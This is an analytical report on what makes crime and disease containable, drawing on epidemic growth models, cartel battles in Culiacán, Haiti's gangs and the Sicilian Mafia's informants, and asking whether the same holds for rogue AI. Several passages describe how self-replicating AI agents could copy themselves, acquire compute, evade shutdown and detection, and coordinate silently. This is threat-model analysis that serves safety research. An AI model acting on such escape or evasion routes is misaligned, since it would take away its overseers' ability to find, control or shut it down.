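# What makes crime and disease containable, and whether it would hold for rogue AI

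## What containment means and what it depends on

In most countries, the police keep organized crime in check, and immune systems and health services do the same with most infectious diseases. Some people expect artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control to become a similar problem, one that persists but stays limited in size. Whether they are right depends on what makes crime and disease containable, and on how much of that would apply to AI.

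### Containment and elimination

Containment means keeping a threat's numbers and harm below a tolerable level, without necessarily eliminating it. Public health distinguishes control, elimination and eradication, using definitions that a workshop of specialists worked out in 1997 (Dowdle, *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*). Control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level and takes continued effort to maintain, as with diarrhoeal disease. Elimination reduces cases to zero in one region, and also takes continued effort. Eradication reduces cases to zero worldwide and permanently, so the effort can stop. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2025, *How to use elimination and eradication correctly in infectious disease reporting*).

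Containment corresponds to Dowdle's "control", so defenders have to keep working indefinitely. They also have to judge how many surviving attackers are tolerable, which depends on how much damage one can do. A city can tolerate several hundred pickpockets. If a single surviving copy of an AI system could cause a catastrophe, the tolerable number would be zero, and containing the system would be no easier than eliminating it.

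### What counts as rogue AI

A trained AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and large enough computers can run a copy. Some developers keep their weights on their own servers, while others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can take a series of actions by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that agents pursue goals with little or no human oversight.

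A rogue AI is an AI system that acts outside the control of any person or organization entitled to direct it. Yoshua Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* instead calls an autonomous system "potentially rogue" if it could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humanity. A definition based on control works better than one based on harm for a comparison with crime and disease, since most criminals and microbes are not catastrophic.

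An AI system that follows a criminal's orders is a different problem from rogue AI, closer to ordinary crime with a better tool. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI that has escaped control, makes the same distinction. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), an experimental study, similarly separates self-copying AI that people launch on purpose from agents that copy themselves on their own initiative. The distinction can blur, because someone who releases a self-copying program and then loses the means to recall it has made a rogue one.

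The closest counterpart to a gang or an epidemic is what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls rogue replication, in which one or a few agents become able to copy themselves, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The resulting population keeps running after the task its owner set is over, and may include copies the owner believes were switched off.

### Five conditions

In this report, "attacker" means a criminal, a microbe or a rogue AI, although microbes have no intentions. When defenders contain attackers, some or all of five conditions usually hold.

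Defenders normally have a capability edge, a lead in skill, knowledge, money and equipment. A national police force can pay for laboratories, wiretaps and informers on a scale that no street gang can match, and people have antibiotics to use against bacteria. The edge lasts because attackers adapt more slowly than defenders. Counterfeiters need time to copy the security features of a new banknote, and the measles virus has changed so little that a vaccine made from a 1950s strain still works.

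Attackers also face a replication limit, a cap on how fast they can add members, cells or copies. A gang has to find, test and train each recruit. A respiratory virus can't spread until its host meets somebody else. In the influenza data used in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004), the average interval between one infection and the next is about three days.

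Then there is the monopoly on force: only the defenders can, by right and in practice, seize, confine or destroy the other side. The police can lock up a burglar and the burglar cannot lock up the police. A hospital can isolate a patient, and the virus has no way to stop it. None of this helps without recognition, the ability to tell an attacker from everything harmless at an acceptable rate of error. A witness picks a robber out of a line-up; a doctor knows smallpox by its rash. (Attribution is a narrower matter. It means establishing who or what carried out a particular act.)

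Dowdle's workshop named three signs that a disease might be eradicable: an effective way to interrupt transmission, a practical and accurate diagnostic test, and a pathogen that needs human hosts. These are close to three of the conditions on this list, namely a capability edge, recognition and a limit on replication.

### A model of growth and removal

Suppose each attacker produces *b* new attackers per day on average, and defenders remove attackers at a rate of *d* per attacker per day. The population then changes at the rate *b* minus *d*, and after *t* days a starting number N(0) has become

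N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d) × t)

When *d* equals *b* the numbers hold steady, and when *d* is larger they fall. Containment therefore needs *d* to be at least *b* before the numbers pass the tolerable level.

If *b* = 0.20, five attackers together produce one new attacker each day. With *d* = 0.25, the population shrinks by about 5% a day, and 1,000 attackers dwindle to about 7 in 100 days. With *d* = 0.15, it grows by about 5% a day, doubling in about 14 days, and the same 1,000 attackers become roughly 148,000 in 100 days. The defenders in the second case still work at 60% of the rate of those in the first, and they could report more arrests every week while they lost.

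Epidemiologists use the same rule. Dushoff and Park (2021), in *Speed and strength of an epidemic intervention*, show that a disease cannot spread once an intervention works at least as fast as the epidemic grows. In their COVID-19 example, cases double every three days, a growth rate of about 0.23 per day. To stop that growth, health workers would have to isolate about one in five infected people every day.

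It helps to split *b* into how many new attackers each one produces and how long that takes. Fraser and colleagues give an approximate doubling time for a young outbreak:

doubling time ≈ ln(2) × T / (R − 1)

Here R is the number of people one case infects, and T is the average time from one infection to the next. With R = 2 and T = 3 days, cases double about every 2 days. If T is 30 days instead, they double about every three weeks, and the defenders have ten times as long to respond.

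Mexico's drug cartels are a real case, though the numbers are rougher. *Reducing cartel recruitment is the only way to lower violence in Mexico* (Prieto-Curiel, Campedelli and Hope, 2023) estimates that in 2021 the cartels recruited 19,300 people, lost 6,500 in fights with one another and lost 5,700 to arrest. Rival cartels therefore removed more members than the state did, but the cartels still had a net gain of about 7,000. The paper puts their total membership at 115,000 in 2012 and 175,000 in 2022, a growth rate that would double it in about 17 years.

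Unlike the simple model, their equations assume that the state makes a fixed number of arrests per week however large the cartels are, so each member's risk of arrest falls as membership grows. For example, 5,700 arrests a year would remove 5% of the 2012 membership but only a little over 3% of the 2022 membership. Partly for that reason, doubling arrests in their simulation still leaves the cartels 6% larger by 2027, while halving recruitment leaves them 11% smaller.

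These figures are uncertain. Nobody has counted cartel members, and the calculation assumes that they make up 10% of the country's dead and missing and 5% of the people the state imprisons. Rojas (2023), in *Reducing cartel recruitment and upholding the rule of law*, objects that the proportion assumed determines the total manpower. The point about fixed capacity still holds, because any police force can process only so many cases a week.

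### What delay costs

If attackers double every 3 days and go undetected for 30 days, they double ten times and are about 1,000 times more numerous when somebody finds them. After 60 days, they are about a million times more numerous. The 3-day doubling time is an assumption, not a measured value for AI. Defenders who shrink the population by 5% a day need more than four months to reverse the first 30 days of growth.

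Drake (2005), in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases*, modeled outbreaks that grow freely until the authorities step in and then decline. The average final size rose roughly exponentially with the delay in intervening. Defenders can shorten this delay. In the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, the average lag between first symptoms and isolation in hospital fell from about six days to about two by the fourth week. For AI, the research organization RAND warns in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* that containment may not work if AI systems gain significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk.

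So far we have treated *b* as constant, but for AI it may not be. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) applies the growth and removal model to populations of AI agents. An addition is a newly active agent that can help add more, so weights copied to a disk do not count until they run. An agent is lost when it runs out of computing budget, loses its access or is shut down. If the agents work separately, only each agent's ability matters, not the size of the group. If they collaborate, a larger group succeeds more often at breaking into new computers, so *b* rises with the size of the group, and the group must exceed a critical size to grow. In one example, a group of 16 agents dies out, while a group of more than about 463 of the same agents grows.

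The values in that example are illustrative, and the basic model ignores that a large group may be easier to spot. If the model is roughly right, though, a small escape might fade with little intervention, and defenders facing a large one would only need to push it below the critical size. A test on a handful of agents would also be weak evidence of what thousands could do.

### Where each condition enters the model

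The removal rate *d* is roughly the share of attackers that defenders find each day multiplied by the share of those that they remove. Defenders who find 30% a day and remove half of those reach *d* = 0.15 and lose if *b* = 0.20. If they remove five out of six, *d* is 0.25 and they win.

| Condition | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capability edge | *d* and *b* | Better investigators and drugs raise *d*; better locks and vaccines lower *b* |
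| Slower attacker adaptation | *d* over time | Methods that work today keep working, so *d* does not decay |
| Replication limit | *b* | Caps the number of new attackers per day |
| Monopoly on force | *d* | Turns finding an attacker into removing it |
| Recognition | *d* and the delay | Sets the share found each day and how long the first attackers go unseen |

Even an otherwise perfect defense can fail if a threat spreads before anyone recognizes it. Fraser and colleagues calculated how much early spread is too much for disease control. If hospitals isolate every patient perfectly at the first symptom, they stop an outbreak only when each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person before symptoms appear. By the estimates from Hong Kong, a SARS patient infected two to four people in all, with less than 11% of transmission before symptoms. That is at most 0.44 people infected before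 symptoms, so isolation could work. For pandemic influenza, Fraser and colleagues put the share of transmission before symptoms at 30 to 50%, so isolation alone fails once each case infects more than about two or three people.

Defenders who cannot recognize attackers can still act against everyone. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* explains that measures aimed only at observed cases use resources efficiently but are often not enough, while mass vaccination or preventive culling is likely to contain the epidemic, but at a high cost. The equivalent for AI would be to switch off large numbers of computers, most of them not running rogue AI.

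### Three assumptions about AI

Rogue AI would differ from criminals and microbes most sharply under three assumptions: comparable intelligence, digital copying and machine-speed change.

Comparable intelligence means that the rogue system is about as capable as the people and machines trying to stop it. How much of the capability edge then remains depends partly on the defenders' own AI, since one proposal is to have good AI police bad AI. Bengio argues that a computer with human-level learning abilities would generally surpass people because of its memory, bandwidth and ability to copy itself. Comparable intelligence is a more modest assumption, and a more useful one to test, because a defense that fails against an equally capable system is very unlikely to hold against a more capable one.

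Digital copying weakens the limit on replication. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working replica, with weights, program code and the software environment they need, on other machines without human supervision. Such a copy needs no upbringing or training, and Bengio adds that copies can pool what each learns. But every copy still needs a computer that can run it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* notes that the most capable models may require specialized infrastructure, but that this barrier is not fixed, since smaller open-weight models are improving quickly.

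Machine-speed change means the system can revise its methods in minutes or hours, while a gang might need months. This affects adaptation, and therefore how long any given value of *d* lasts. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copying and adaptation together create evolutionary pressure: copies that evade detection better, or earn money more efficiently, displace the rest. Pathogens evolve under similar pressure, but they depend on chance mutations, whereas an AI system could also change itself deliberately.

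None of the three assumptions directly removes recognition or the monopoly on force. However fast an AI system copies and changes itself, it runs on machines that somebody owns. An owner who knows the system is there can unplug the machine, unless something prevents it.

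## The state's advantage in force, tested in Culiacán in 2019 and 2023

A state's monopoly on force is easiest to study where someone has challenged it. Mexican soldiers have twice arrested Ovidio Guzmán, a leader of the Sinaloa cartel, in or near Culiacán, the capital of the state of Sinaloa. He is a son of the cartel's imprisoned former chief, Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, and US prosecutors indicted him for drug trafficking in 2018. His gunmen got him back within hours of the first arrest, in October 2019, but failed when they tried again after the second, in January 2023.

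### October 2019

The United States asked for Guzmán's arrest in September 2019, and a special army unit reached Culiacán on October 9. Borderland Beat's *SEDENA version of Chronological details of events in the Culiacan chaos* (2019) reproduces the defense ministry's timeline of the operation. At about 2:30 p.m. on October 17, the unit moved on a house in Tres Ríos, a Culiacán district. Gunmen with .50-caliber weapons began attacking twenty minutes later. By 3:15 the soldiers had Guzmán outside, and they told him to phone his brother and call off the attacks. The brother refused and threatened the soldiers and their families.

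Army planners had placed four more teams in an outer ring, but gunmen cut off three of them, according to iNFOnews' *Mexican soldiers told Chapo’s son to call to stop attacks*. Other gunmen seized bridges, burned vehicles at intersections, attacked a housing complex for military families and took two officers and nine soldiers hostage. About 50 inmates broke out of the local prison. The cartel offered the commander holding Guzmán $3 million and, when he refused, threatened to kill him and his family. At 6:49 p.m. the government's security cabinet ordered a withdrawal. The soldiers let Guzmán go, and the cartel freed its hostages.

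The cartel probably had more people on the streets than the government, which by common estimates had about 350. *El culiacanazo* (Lau Piña, 2024) cites an army report of at least 385 gunmen. *The Battles After the Battle* (Lettieri, Farfán-Méndez and Johnson), a collection of essays on the day, gives an official figure of 800, though the essayist who cites it thinks the true number was much higher. Between 13 and 15 people died, including three bystanders by one official count. It is unclear how many of the others died on each side. The ministry's timeline mentions one dead member of the National Guard, a new federal security force, while a count that Lau Piña repeats lists seven dead soldiers.

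The defense secretary admitted the next day that his forces had acted hastily, as Mexico News Daily's *Military admits poor planning, hasty actions led to Culiacán shootouts* reports. They had moved in before they had a search warrant. *Inteligencia y contrainteligencia militar frente a fallos y desafíos* (Mendoza-Cortés, 2020) adds that analysts had assumed the cartel was weaker after El Chapo's extradition and that the security agencies did not share information properly.

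President Andrés Manuel López Obrador defended the release by saying that capturing one criminal was not worth the lives of residents. The danger to residents did constrain the army, which could perhaps have fought its way to the house, but only through a city full of the people it was supposed to protect.

### January 2023

The second attempt followed six months of intelligence work, according to Debate's *Confirma Sedena detención de Ovidio Guzmán tras operativo en Culiacán, Sinaloa* (2023). In the early hours of January 5, soldiers captured Guzmán in Jesús María, a small town outside the city. *Mexico says 3,586 soldiers involved in operation to capture El Chapo's son* (Norman-Diamond, 2023) reports that the government used 3,586 soldiers. That is about ten times the 2019 force.

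Mexico News Daily's *Fallout from Ovidio Guzmán’s arrest in Sinaloa leaves 29 dead* reports that the cartel responded much as before, with 19 blockades and around 12 hours of attacks. This time the army sent helicopter gunships against a convoy of 25 cartel vehicles. Gunmen forced down two military aircraft and stormed the airport to stop the government from flying Guzmán out, but the army had expected this and put him on a helicopter to Mexico City instead. Ten soldiers, one police officer and 19 suspected cartel members died, and 35 soldiers and 17 police officers were wounded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mexico offers blow-by-blow account of the deadly fight* (2023).

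The cartel had not grown weaker in the meantime. The director of a local news outlet told the Los Angeles Times that he believed it had more weapons than three years earlier. La Voz reports that López Obrador attributed the 2023 operation's success to its location on the outskirts of the city rather than in the middle. The two operations also differed in time of day, number of troops, aircraft and planned way out, so it is hard to say how much each factor contributed. The government may also have been more willing to accept losses because the US president was due to visit within days.

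For one afternoon in 2019, the cartel had more guns in Culiacán than the government did. The government had more troops and aircraft overall, but those stationed elsewhere were of little use while gunmen held the roads and ministers had to decide within four hours. They mattered much more over the next three years, because the government could choose another place to try again and needed to succeed only once. The cartel could not attack the government in Mexico City in the same way.

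Once the federal troops left, the cartel had the advantage in force. Residents knew that the cartel would still be there, which is one reason many of them may have kept supporting it.

### What a state has in reserve

A state's reserve depends first on taxes. Lau Piña points out that even as the army was losing in Culiacán, the state kept supplying electricity and water, maintaining roads and collecting taxes. The defeat did not affect the revenue that pays for soldiers. Cartels also have income, sometimes a lot, but nobody has reliable accounts of it to compare with a government budget.

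Manpower is easier to compare, though only roughly. The National Guard started in 2019 with about 60,000 people transferred from the army, the navy and the federal police. Prieto-Curiel and colleagues' 2022 estimate for all the cartels together is nearly three times as large. The state also has the army and navy, but its advantage comes less from numbers than from having its forces under one command, while the cartels fight each other, and from being able to send thousands of people to one town.

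The state needs intelligence, courts and prisons to turn its advantage in force into the lasting removal of criminals. Without intelligence, 3,586 soldiers would not have known which town to go to. Without courts and prisons, an arrest takes someone off the street for a few days at most, and the 2019 breakout shows how weak a local prison can be. Foreign allies can provide some of what a state lacks. US investigators helped to find Ovidio Guzmán in 2019, and Mexico extradited him to the United States in September 2023. El Chapo is serving a life sentence there, far from any gunmen who might want to storm the prison.

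### The monopoly on force

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. A state can meet this definition even though muggers also use force, because few people think a mugger has a right to and the police can usually stop him. The definition therefore requires both that people accept the state's claim and that the state can enforce it. The five conditions in this report depend only on the second requirement, because a virus can't accept or reject the state's claim.

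Legitimacy helps a state use force against human attackers, because a police force that people regard as legitimate gets tips and witnesses. An essayist in Lettieri and colleagues writes that more than 150,000 people in Sinaloa have some direct relationship with drug trafficking, and that neighbors often hide gunmen from their pursuers. He traces part of the hostility toward the state to abuses by soldiers in rural communities from the 1970s onward. Such a loss of legitimacy makes it harder for the state to find the people it wants to arrest.

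Lau Piña argues that the state's monopoly on force was never as complete as Weber's definition suggests. He says the extent of a state's control depends on what it negotiates with other armed groups at particular times and places. Culiacán fits this view better than it fits the idea of a failed state, because the Mexican government could enter the city but could not hold a prisoner there that afternoon in 2019.

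### Why most criminals hide

Traffickers usually keep a low profile instead of fighting the state, as Lessing (2014) notes in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, a study of Mexico, Brazil and Colombia. Rebels can hope to win a war against the state. By one count he cites, 24% of the civil wars fought over control of a central government ended in a military victory for the rebels. A cartel has no such prospect, because even if it beat the army, no other country would accept a government that legalized its own drug trade. Cartels that fight are therefore trying to change what officials do, most often by threatening police officers and judges while offering them bribes. The offer to the commander in Culiacán followed this pattern, and when he refused, the cartel put pressure on his superiors.

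Lessing's main claim is that a crackdown can make such fighting more or less attractive, depending on whom it hits. A simplified version of his model shows why. Let *h* be what a group loses to the state if it hides, *f* what it loses if it fights, and *g* what it saves on bribes because officials fear it. Fighting pays when

g > f − h

Take *h* = 10, *f* = 15 and *g* = 4. Fighting costs an extra 5 and gains only 4, so the group hides. Now suppose the government cracks down on everyone and adds 10 to both losses. The extra cost of fighting is still 5. But corrupt officials can charge more for looking away, so frightening them is worth more. If *g* rises to 8, the group fights. If the government instead adds the 10 only for groups that fight, the extra cost becomes 15 and the group goes on hiding. (The numbers are invented.)

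Lessing calls the second policy conditional repression. He concludes that enough of it can always persuade cartels to hide, whatever the state's overall strength. In Rio de Janeiro, his main example, police killed 1,330 civilians in 2007, after decades of militarized crackdowns. The next year the state began a program that came down harder on gangs that fought, and by 2012 violence between gangs and the state had fallen by 68%. In Mexico, President Felipe Calderón pursued all cartels "without distinction" from 2006, and violence between cartels and the state rose about ninefold.

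Two cases can't prove the theory, and much else differed between them. Rio's gains also didn't last. The program weakened in the mid-2010s, and police killings later passed the 2007 level. The theory also leaves out most of the killing in Mexico, where about 88% of drug-related homicides were among cartels. Still, it explains why a group able to seize a city so rarely does, which strength alone does not explain. In an essay in the Culiacán collection, Farfán-Méndez interprets the 2019 battle as evidence of restraint. She writes that the cartel even tried to suppress a ballad celebrating the day. Three months after the battle, Guzmán attended his sister's wedding in the city's cathedral, undisturbed and with no assault weapons on show.

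Conditional repression requires a government to be able to tell which group broke the rules, as well as having the force to punish it. If the government can't tell and punishes every group, those that held back gain nothing by doing so. Conditional repression also works only on attackers who foresee punishment and want to avoid it, so it would not work against microbes.

### More captures, and what followed

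Mexico has since stepped up its operations under pressure from US President Donald Trump and with US intelligence support, according to PBS News' *Mexico’s most powerful cartels adapt* (2026). On November 20, 2026, Mexican forces captured Fausto Isidro Meza Flores, one of the FBI's ten most wanted fugitives, in Guasave, also in Sinaloa. *Drones, mensajes y diversión* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the two countries had shared intelligence for weeks to track him.

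As in 2019, the target was in a city and the cartel tried to cut off reinforcements. Gunmen attacked soldiers on their way to Guasave and killed four, according to Xinhua's *11 killed in operation to capture Mexican top drug kingpin* (2026). Seven suspected gunmen also died. But the cartel did not free the prisoner. The forces had a perimeter around the building and helicopters overhead, and they flew him to Mexico City within hours.

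A state can win nearly every confrontation and still fail to keep the harm at a tolerable level. The capture may not make Sinaloa safer. Experts quoted in *Cartel leader captured in northern Mexico in a bloody firefight* (Janetsky, Sánchez and Urista, 2026) warned that removing leaders could set off another wave of violence. That happened after US agents arrested Ismael Zambada, a founder of the Sinaloa cartel, in July 2024. His followers blamed El Chapo's sons, and the war between the two factions, which began that September, has left more than 4,000 people dead or missing.

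### Haiti, where the reserve ran out

Haiti's gangs used tactics much like those in Culiacán, but against a much weaker state. In early 2024 they attacked the main prisons in the capital, Port-au-Prince, and thousands of inmates escaped. Gunfire closed the international airport while the prime minister was abroad, and he announced his resignation within two weeks. Haiti had no large army elsewhere in the country to retake the city. Rival gangs had also joined forces, so the state could no longer count on them to weaken each other.

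In July 2025 a senior UN official told the Security Council that gangs controlled about 90% of Port-au-Prince. That September the Council authorized a Gang Suppression Force of up to 5,550 people to replace a smaller mission led by Kenya. According to Le Nouvelliste's *Antonio Guterres reconnaît des « avancées fragmentées et fragiles des forces de sécurité »* (2026), the UN Secretary-General's report of July 2026 describes the security forces' gains as fragmented and fragile, and the gangs as still influential across much of the capital region. *UN puts new focus on containing Haiti's gang violence* (Tubman, 2026) reports that the United States is heavily involved with money, logistics and diplomacy. Haiti lacks a reserve force of its own and is, in effect, relying on other countries for one. Regaining ground this way has been slow because gangs can recruit and collect money in the neighborhoods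 they hold while the outside force is still assembling.

Borrowed force can work only because gang members live in particular neighborhoods, where soldiers can go. Guzmán also had to sleep somewhere, so the army could capture him and fly him out of Sinaloa. His brothers could take over his business, but they needed houses, trucks and gunmen too. An AI system has no body to capture, so the nearest equivalent would be control over the machines it runs on.

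## Why trust limits the size of criminal organizations, as the Sicilian Mafia shows

A state can use force only on people it can find, and it often finds them because an insider informs on them. Any of the gunmen who freed Ovidio Guzmán in 2019 could later have testified against him. A criminal organization takes this risk with everyone it admits, which limits how many people it can admit and how quickly. The Sicilian Mafia, whose members call it Cosa Nostra ("our thing"), found several ways to reduce the risk. These methods worked for decades, until a few dozen members testified against hundreds of others in the 1980s.

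### Why illegal businesses tend to stay small

In the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985), the economist Peter Reuter examines how banning a trade changes it. Courts no longer enforce its contracts, the police can seize its assets, and everyone in it risks arrest. The people running it therefore have to hide information that a legal firm would give its customers, lenders and job applicants.

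A heroin wholesaler can't safely advertise a job, check references or sue a worker who breaks a contract, as a legal employer can. His new worker may soon know enough to have him arrested, and has a reason to talk, because the police will generally let a minor figure go free in return for evidence against a more important one. The boss can't win his own freedom by informing on his staff, so he has more to fear from them than they have from him. Workers also have to fear each other, so a boss who brings many of them together may have to pay each one more for the added risk. Reliable workers are also scarce, and an undercover policeman who rose quickly in an illegal lottery attributed his rise to being able to turn up on time.

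Borrowing is just as hard, because illegal businesses keep few records and an auditor who knew their accounts would make an ideal informant. These businesses therefore have to grow out of their own profits, which Reuter thinks may limit their size more than anything else. This matters little to a heroin importer, who can double his capital in one deal, but a lot to an illegal lottery, which needs large cash reserves. The business also tends to end with its owner, because customers are loyal to the individual seller. A brand name would help the police, and anyone could copy it.

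Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein had earlier studied bookmaking, loansharking and illegal lotteries in New York in the mid-1970s. They found many small, short-lived businesses, although officials believed that a single group controlled such markets. One group of bookmakers tried to fix prices and failed because it could not identify and coerce all its competitors. New York may be unusual, and the economic argument predicts only that a business will be smaller than it would be if it were legal, not how small. Reuter and Tonry (2020) still argue in *Organized Crime* that films and the news media make organized crime look bigger and more profitable than it is.

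### How Cosa Nostra kept its members quiet

People cooperate because they fear punishment, expect to benefit, believe they should, or are friends or relatives. Gambetta (2000) argues in *Mafia* that the Sicilian Mafia uses all four motives at once. These motives can partly replace one another. For example, the more members believe in *omertà*, the rule of silence, the less violence the bosses need.

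Relatives are less likely to betray each other, and they expect to work together for a long time. But a family has only so many capable criminals. According to the encyclopedia article *Mafia, The*, Mafia groups passed over members' sons who lacked "criminal reliability" in favor of promising delinquents from other families. They also distrusted members who tried to bring in many relatives. Catino's *Mafia Organizations* likewise describes recruitment as a trade-off between admitting relatives and finding the most skilled people.

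An initiation ceremony gives outsiders some of the obligations of relatives. The new member holds a burning picture of a saint while his sponsor pricks his finger, and he swears lifelong loyalty and silence on pain of death. This too works only on a small scale. Reuter points out that a boss who tried to treat many employees as family would not be believable and would have to spend a lot on them.

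A boss needs to spend little to keep people silent when they believe in silence, though Gambetta notes that outsiders can't tell belief from fear. Violence is more expensive because he has to pay enforcers. He also can't hold a proper trial, so he will sometimes punish the wrong person, and innocent members who know this want more money for the danger. Too much violence can also make people talk when it was meant to keep them silent. Gambetta reports that most people who went over to the police were widows of mafiosi whom other mafiosi had killed. Paying members to be loyal also has hidden costs, such as supporting them or their families after an arrest or a death.

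Trust also limits the service the Mafia sells. Gambetta quotes a Naples coachman who complained in 1863 that he had bought a bad horse because his protector in the Camorra, the local counterpart of the Mafia, was in jail. The protector used to oversee horse sales, and both buyers and sellers paid him. Gambetta suggests that such a guarantor would vouch for only a few sellers, because he could not check every sale and one bad horse sold behind his back could ruin his reputation.

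### Efficiency against security

A group can protect itself by telling its members less, but then they work less well together. In one of Reuter's examples, the workers who dilute a wholesaler's heroin go to a certain café every Thursday, where they receive instructions for a deal that evening. They may not know the wholesaler's real name, so they can reveal little if the police catch them. But small, scattered teams are less productive and harder to manage.

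The criminologist Carlo Morselli and two colleagues called this the efficiency–security trade-off in 2007. Members with many connections can coordinate quickly, but each of these members exposes more of the others. The best balance depends partly on how often the group has to act. Drug traffickers need regular income, so they have to keep communicating, while terrorists preparing a single attack can stay almost silent for months.

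In *How to Organize Crime*, Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006) mathematically model the trade-off in sharing information within a criminal organization. Sharing helps members cooperate without courts, but it also gives the police more to find. The best structure may be a hierarchy or a set of separate cells, depending on the circumstances.

Hiring outsiders for particular jobs, as marijuana importers do with pilots, also means fewer people know the whole business. But it lets police pose as those outsiders. US drug agents have set up fake air transport services and waited for smugglers to hire them.

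### The arithmetic of betrayal

Suppose an organization has 100 members, each with a 1% chance of informing in a given year, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that nobody informs is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If each member of a group of 100 has an independent 1% chance of betraying it in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A group of 10 would have a 90% chance of getting through the year without a betrayal, and a group of 500 less than 1%. To be as safe as the group of 10, the group of 100 would need members about ten times as reliable, each with a 0.1% risk. A group that grows quickly is more likely to end up with less reliable members, because it has less time to test each recruit.

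In practice the decisions are not independent, because a war inside the organization or a new offer from prosecutors affects many members at once. Suppose each member's chance of informing is 0.1% in nine years out of ten and 9.1% in the tenth, which still averages 1%. The chance that nobody informs in a randomly chosen year rises to about 81%. In the tenth year, though, about nine people inform, and they can confirm one another's stories.

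In the extreme case, either everyone informs or nobody does, and the chance of silence is 99%. Copies of one AI model might come close to this. At the opposite extreme, the police offer exactly one deal each year and somebody always takes it. Each member may still have a 1% chance of informing, but the chance of silence is zero. The average risk per member is therefore not enough to show how safe a group is.

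The damage also depends on what the informant knows. If the 100 members work in cells of five and know only their own cell, one informant exposes four people instead of 99. But somebody has to connect the cells, and that person can expose far more people.

### Tommaso Buscetta and the Maxi Trial

In the early 1980s, a Cosa Nostra faction from the town of Corleone was killing off its rivals. The investigating magistrate Giovanni Falcone believed the war had killed more than 1,000 people. Tommaso Buscetta, an international drug trafficker, was on the losing side. By Gambetta's account, he decided to talk to the authorities after half his family had been murdered.

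Buscetta began talking to Falcone in July 1984. According to *E cadde Sua Eccellenza l'Omertà* (Dovizio, 2026), he explained Cosa Nostra's rules, punishments and initiation ceremony, and how it organized its local "families" into districts under a provincial Commission. This allowed investigators to connect killings that had seemed unrelated. Another member of the losing side, Salvatore Contorno, started cooperating that October.

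Investigators had more evidence than Buscetta's testimony. The police had already compiled a report on 162 suspects in 1982, partly from Contorno's confidential tips, and Falcone had followed heroin money through banks in several countries. Investigators then checked the confessions against bank records, wiretaps and ballistic tests. Leonardo Vitale, a minor mafioso with a troubled conscience, had revealed many of the same things in 1973, to almost no effect. The authorities thought he was mad, and he spent ten years in a psychiatric prison. The Mafia killed him in December 1984, a few months after his release.

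The Maxi Trial opened in February 1986 in a fortified courtroom built beside Palermo's prison. Prosecutors had charged 475 people, of whom 460 remained after the court separated some cases. The Los Angeles Times' *13 Mafia Leaders Get Life Terms* (1987) reports that 1,314 people testified, including 395 defendants. There were 28 *pentiti*, mafiosi who cooperate with the state. By Dovizio's count, the court convicted 346 defendants in December 1987, sentencing 19 of them to life, and acquitted 114. Time's *Italy Hitting Back Sentences for 338 mafiosi* instead reports 338 convictions among 452 defendants.

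The first appeal went badly for the prosecution, although Dovizio writes that the higher courts confirmed the sentences. l'Unità's *Assolta la cupola mafiosa* (1990) reports that the appeal court, ruling on 386 defendants, imposed only 11 life sentences and reduced most of the other penalties. The court also rejected Buscetta's claim that a single Commission had ordered the most important murders, so nobody stood convicted of killing General Carlo Alberto Dalla Chiesa, the state's chief representative in Palermo. In January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld the convictions and accepted that the Commission existed.

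Meanwhile the Mafia was killing defendants in the trial. L'Unità counted about 27 murders around the time of the first verdict, and at least 22 of the victims were defendants. A few months after the final ruling, Mafia bombs killed Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino.

### How leniency exploits distrust

Prosecutors can make members more likely to inform by offering shorter sentences, and witness protection makes informing less dangerous. Both also affect members who never inform, because each member has to consider whether the others might.

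Take a member who expects 20 years in prison if somebody else informs and he stays silent, or 5 years if he makes a deal first. He considers the danger of revenge as bad as another 5 years. If *q* is the chance that somebody else will inform, he does better to talk when

20 × q > 5 + 5

Silence therefore stops making sense when *q* is above 50%. If each of the others has an independent 1% chance of informing, the group reaches that point at 70 members. Now suppose witness protection makes the danger of revenge only as bad as 1 year in prison. The threshold falls to 30%, and the group reaches it at 37 members. Protection has roughly halved the critical size, even if nobody has used it yet. Once some members reason this way, the others have more cause to worry, so the 1% estimate soon becomes too low.

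These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that one informant can convict everybody and that members care only about their own punishment. Dividing the group into cells would raise the limit, and so would loyalty among members. Still, the calculation explains why bosses can have trouble holding a large group together even when almost every member intends to stay silent.

In practice, the leniency offered to informants has varied a lot. The Los Angeles Times' *The Society on Trial* reports that Italy and the United States both agreed not to prosecute Buscetta. Another informant, Francesco Marino Mannoia, had his sentence cut from 17 years to 10 at the 1990 appeal. But the same court cut the sentence of Bernardo Provenzano, a boss who had not cooperated, from life to 10 years. Leniency is a weak incentive to inform if people who stay silent get equally light sentences.

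The Mafia can also deter members from informing by harming their families. It kidnapped Giuseppe Di Matteo, the young son of an informant, held him for almost two years and strangled him in January 1996. A witness therefore still has a lot to lose if a protection program covers only him. But cooperating can also greatly shorten a prison sentence. Blitz Quotidiano reports that an appeal court confirmed life sentences for five of the boy's killers and a 12-year sentence for Gaspare Spatuzza, who had cooperated.

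Rewards like these can tempt informants to lie or to tell only part of what they know. Prosecutors in Palermo therefore needed the corroborating evidence to convict the right people and to persuade judges who distrusted the *pentiti*. The rewards are also hard on victims, who may see a murderer leave prison early.

### Why Mexican cartels can still be large

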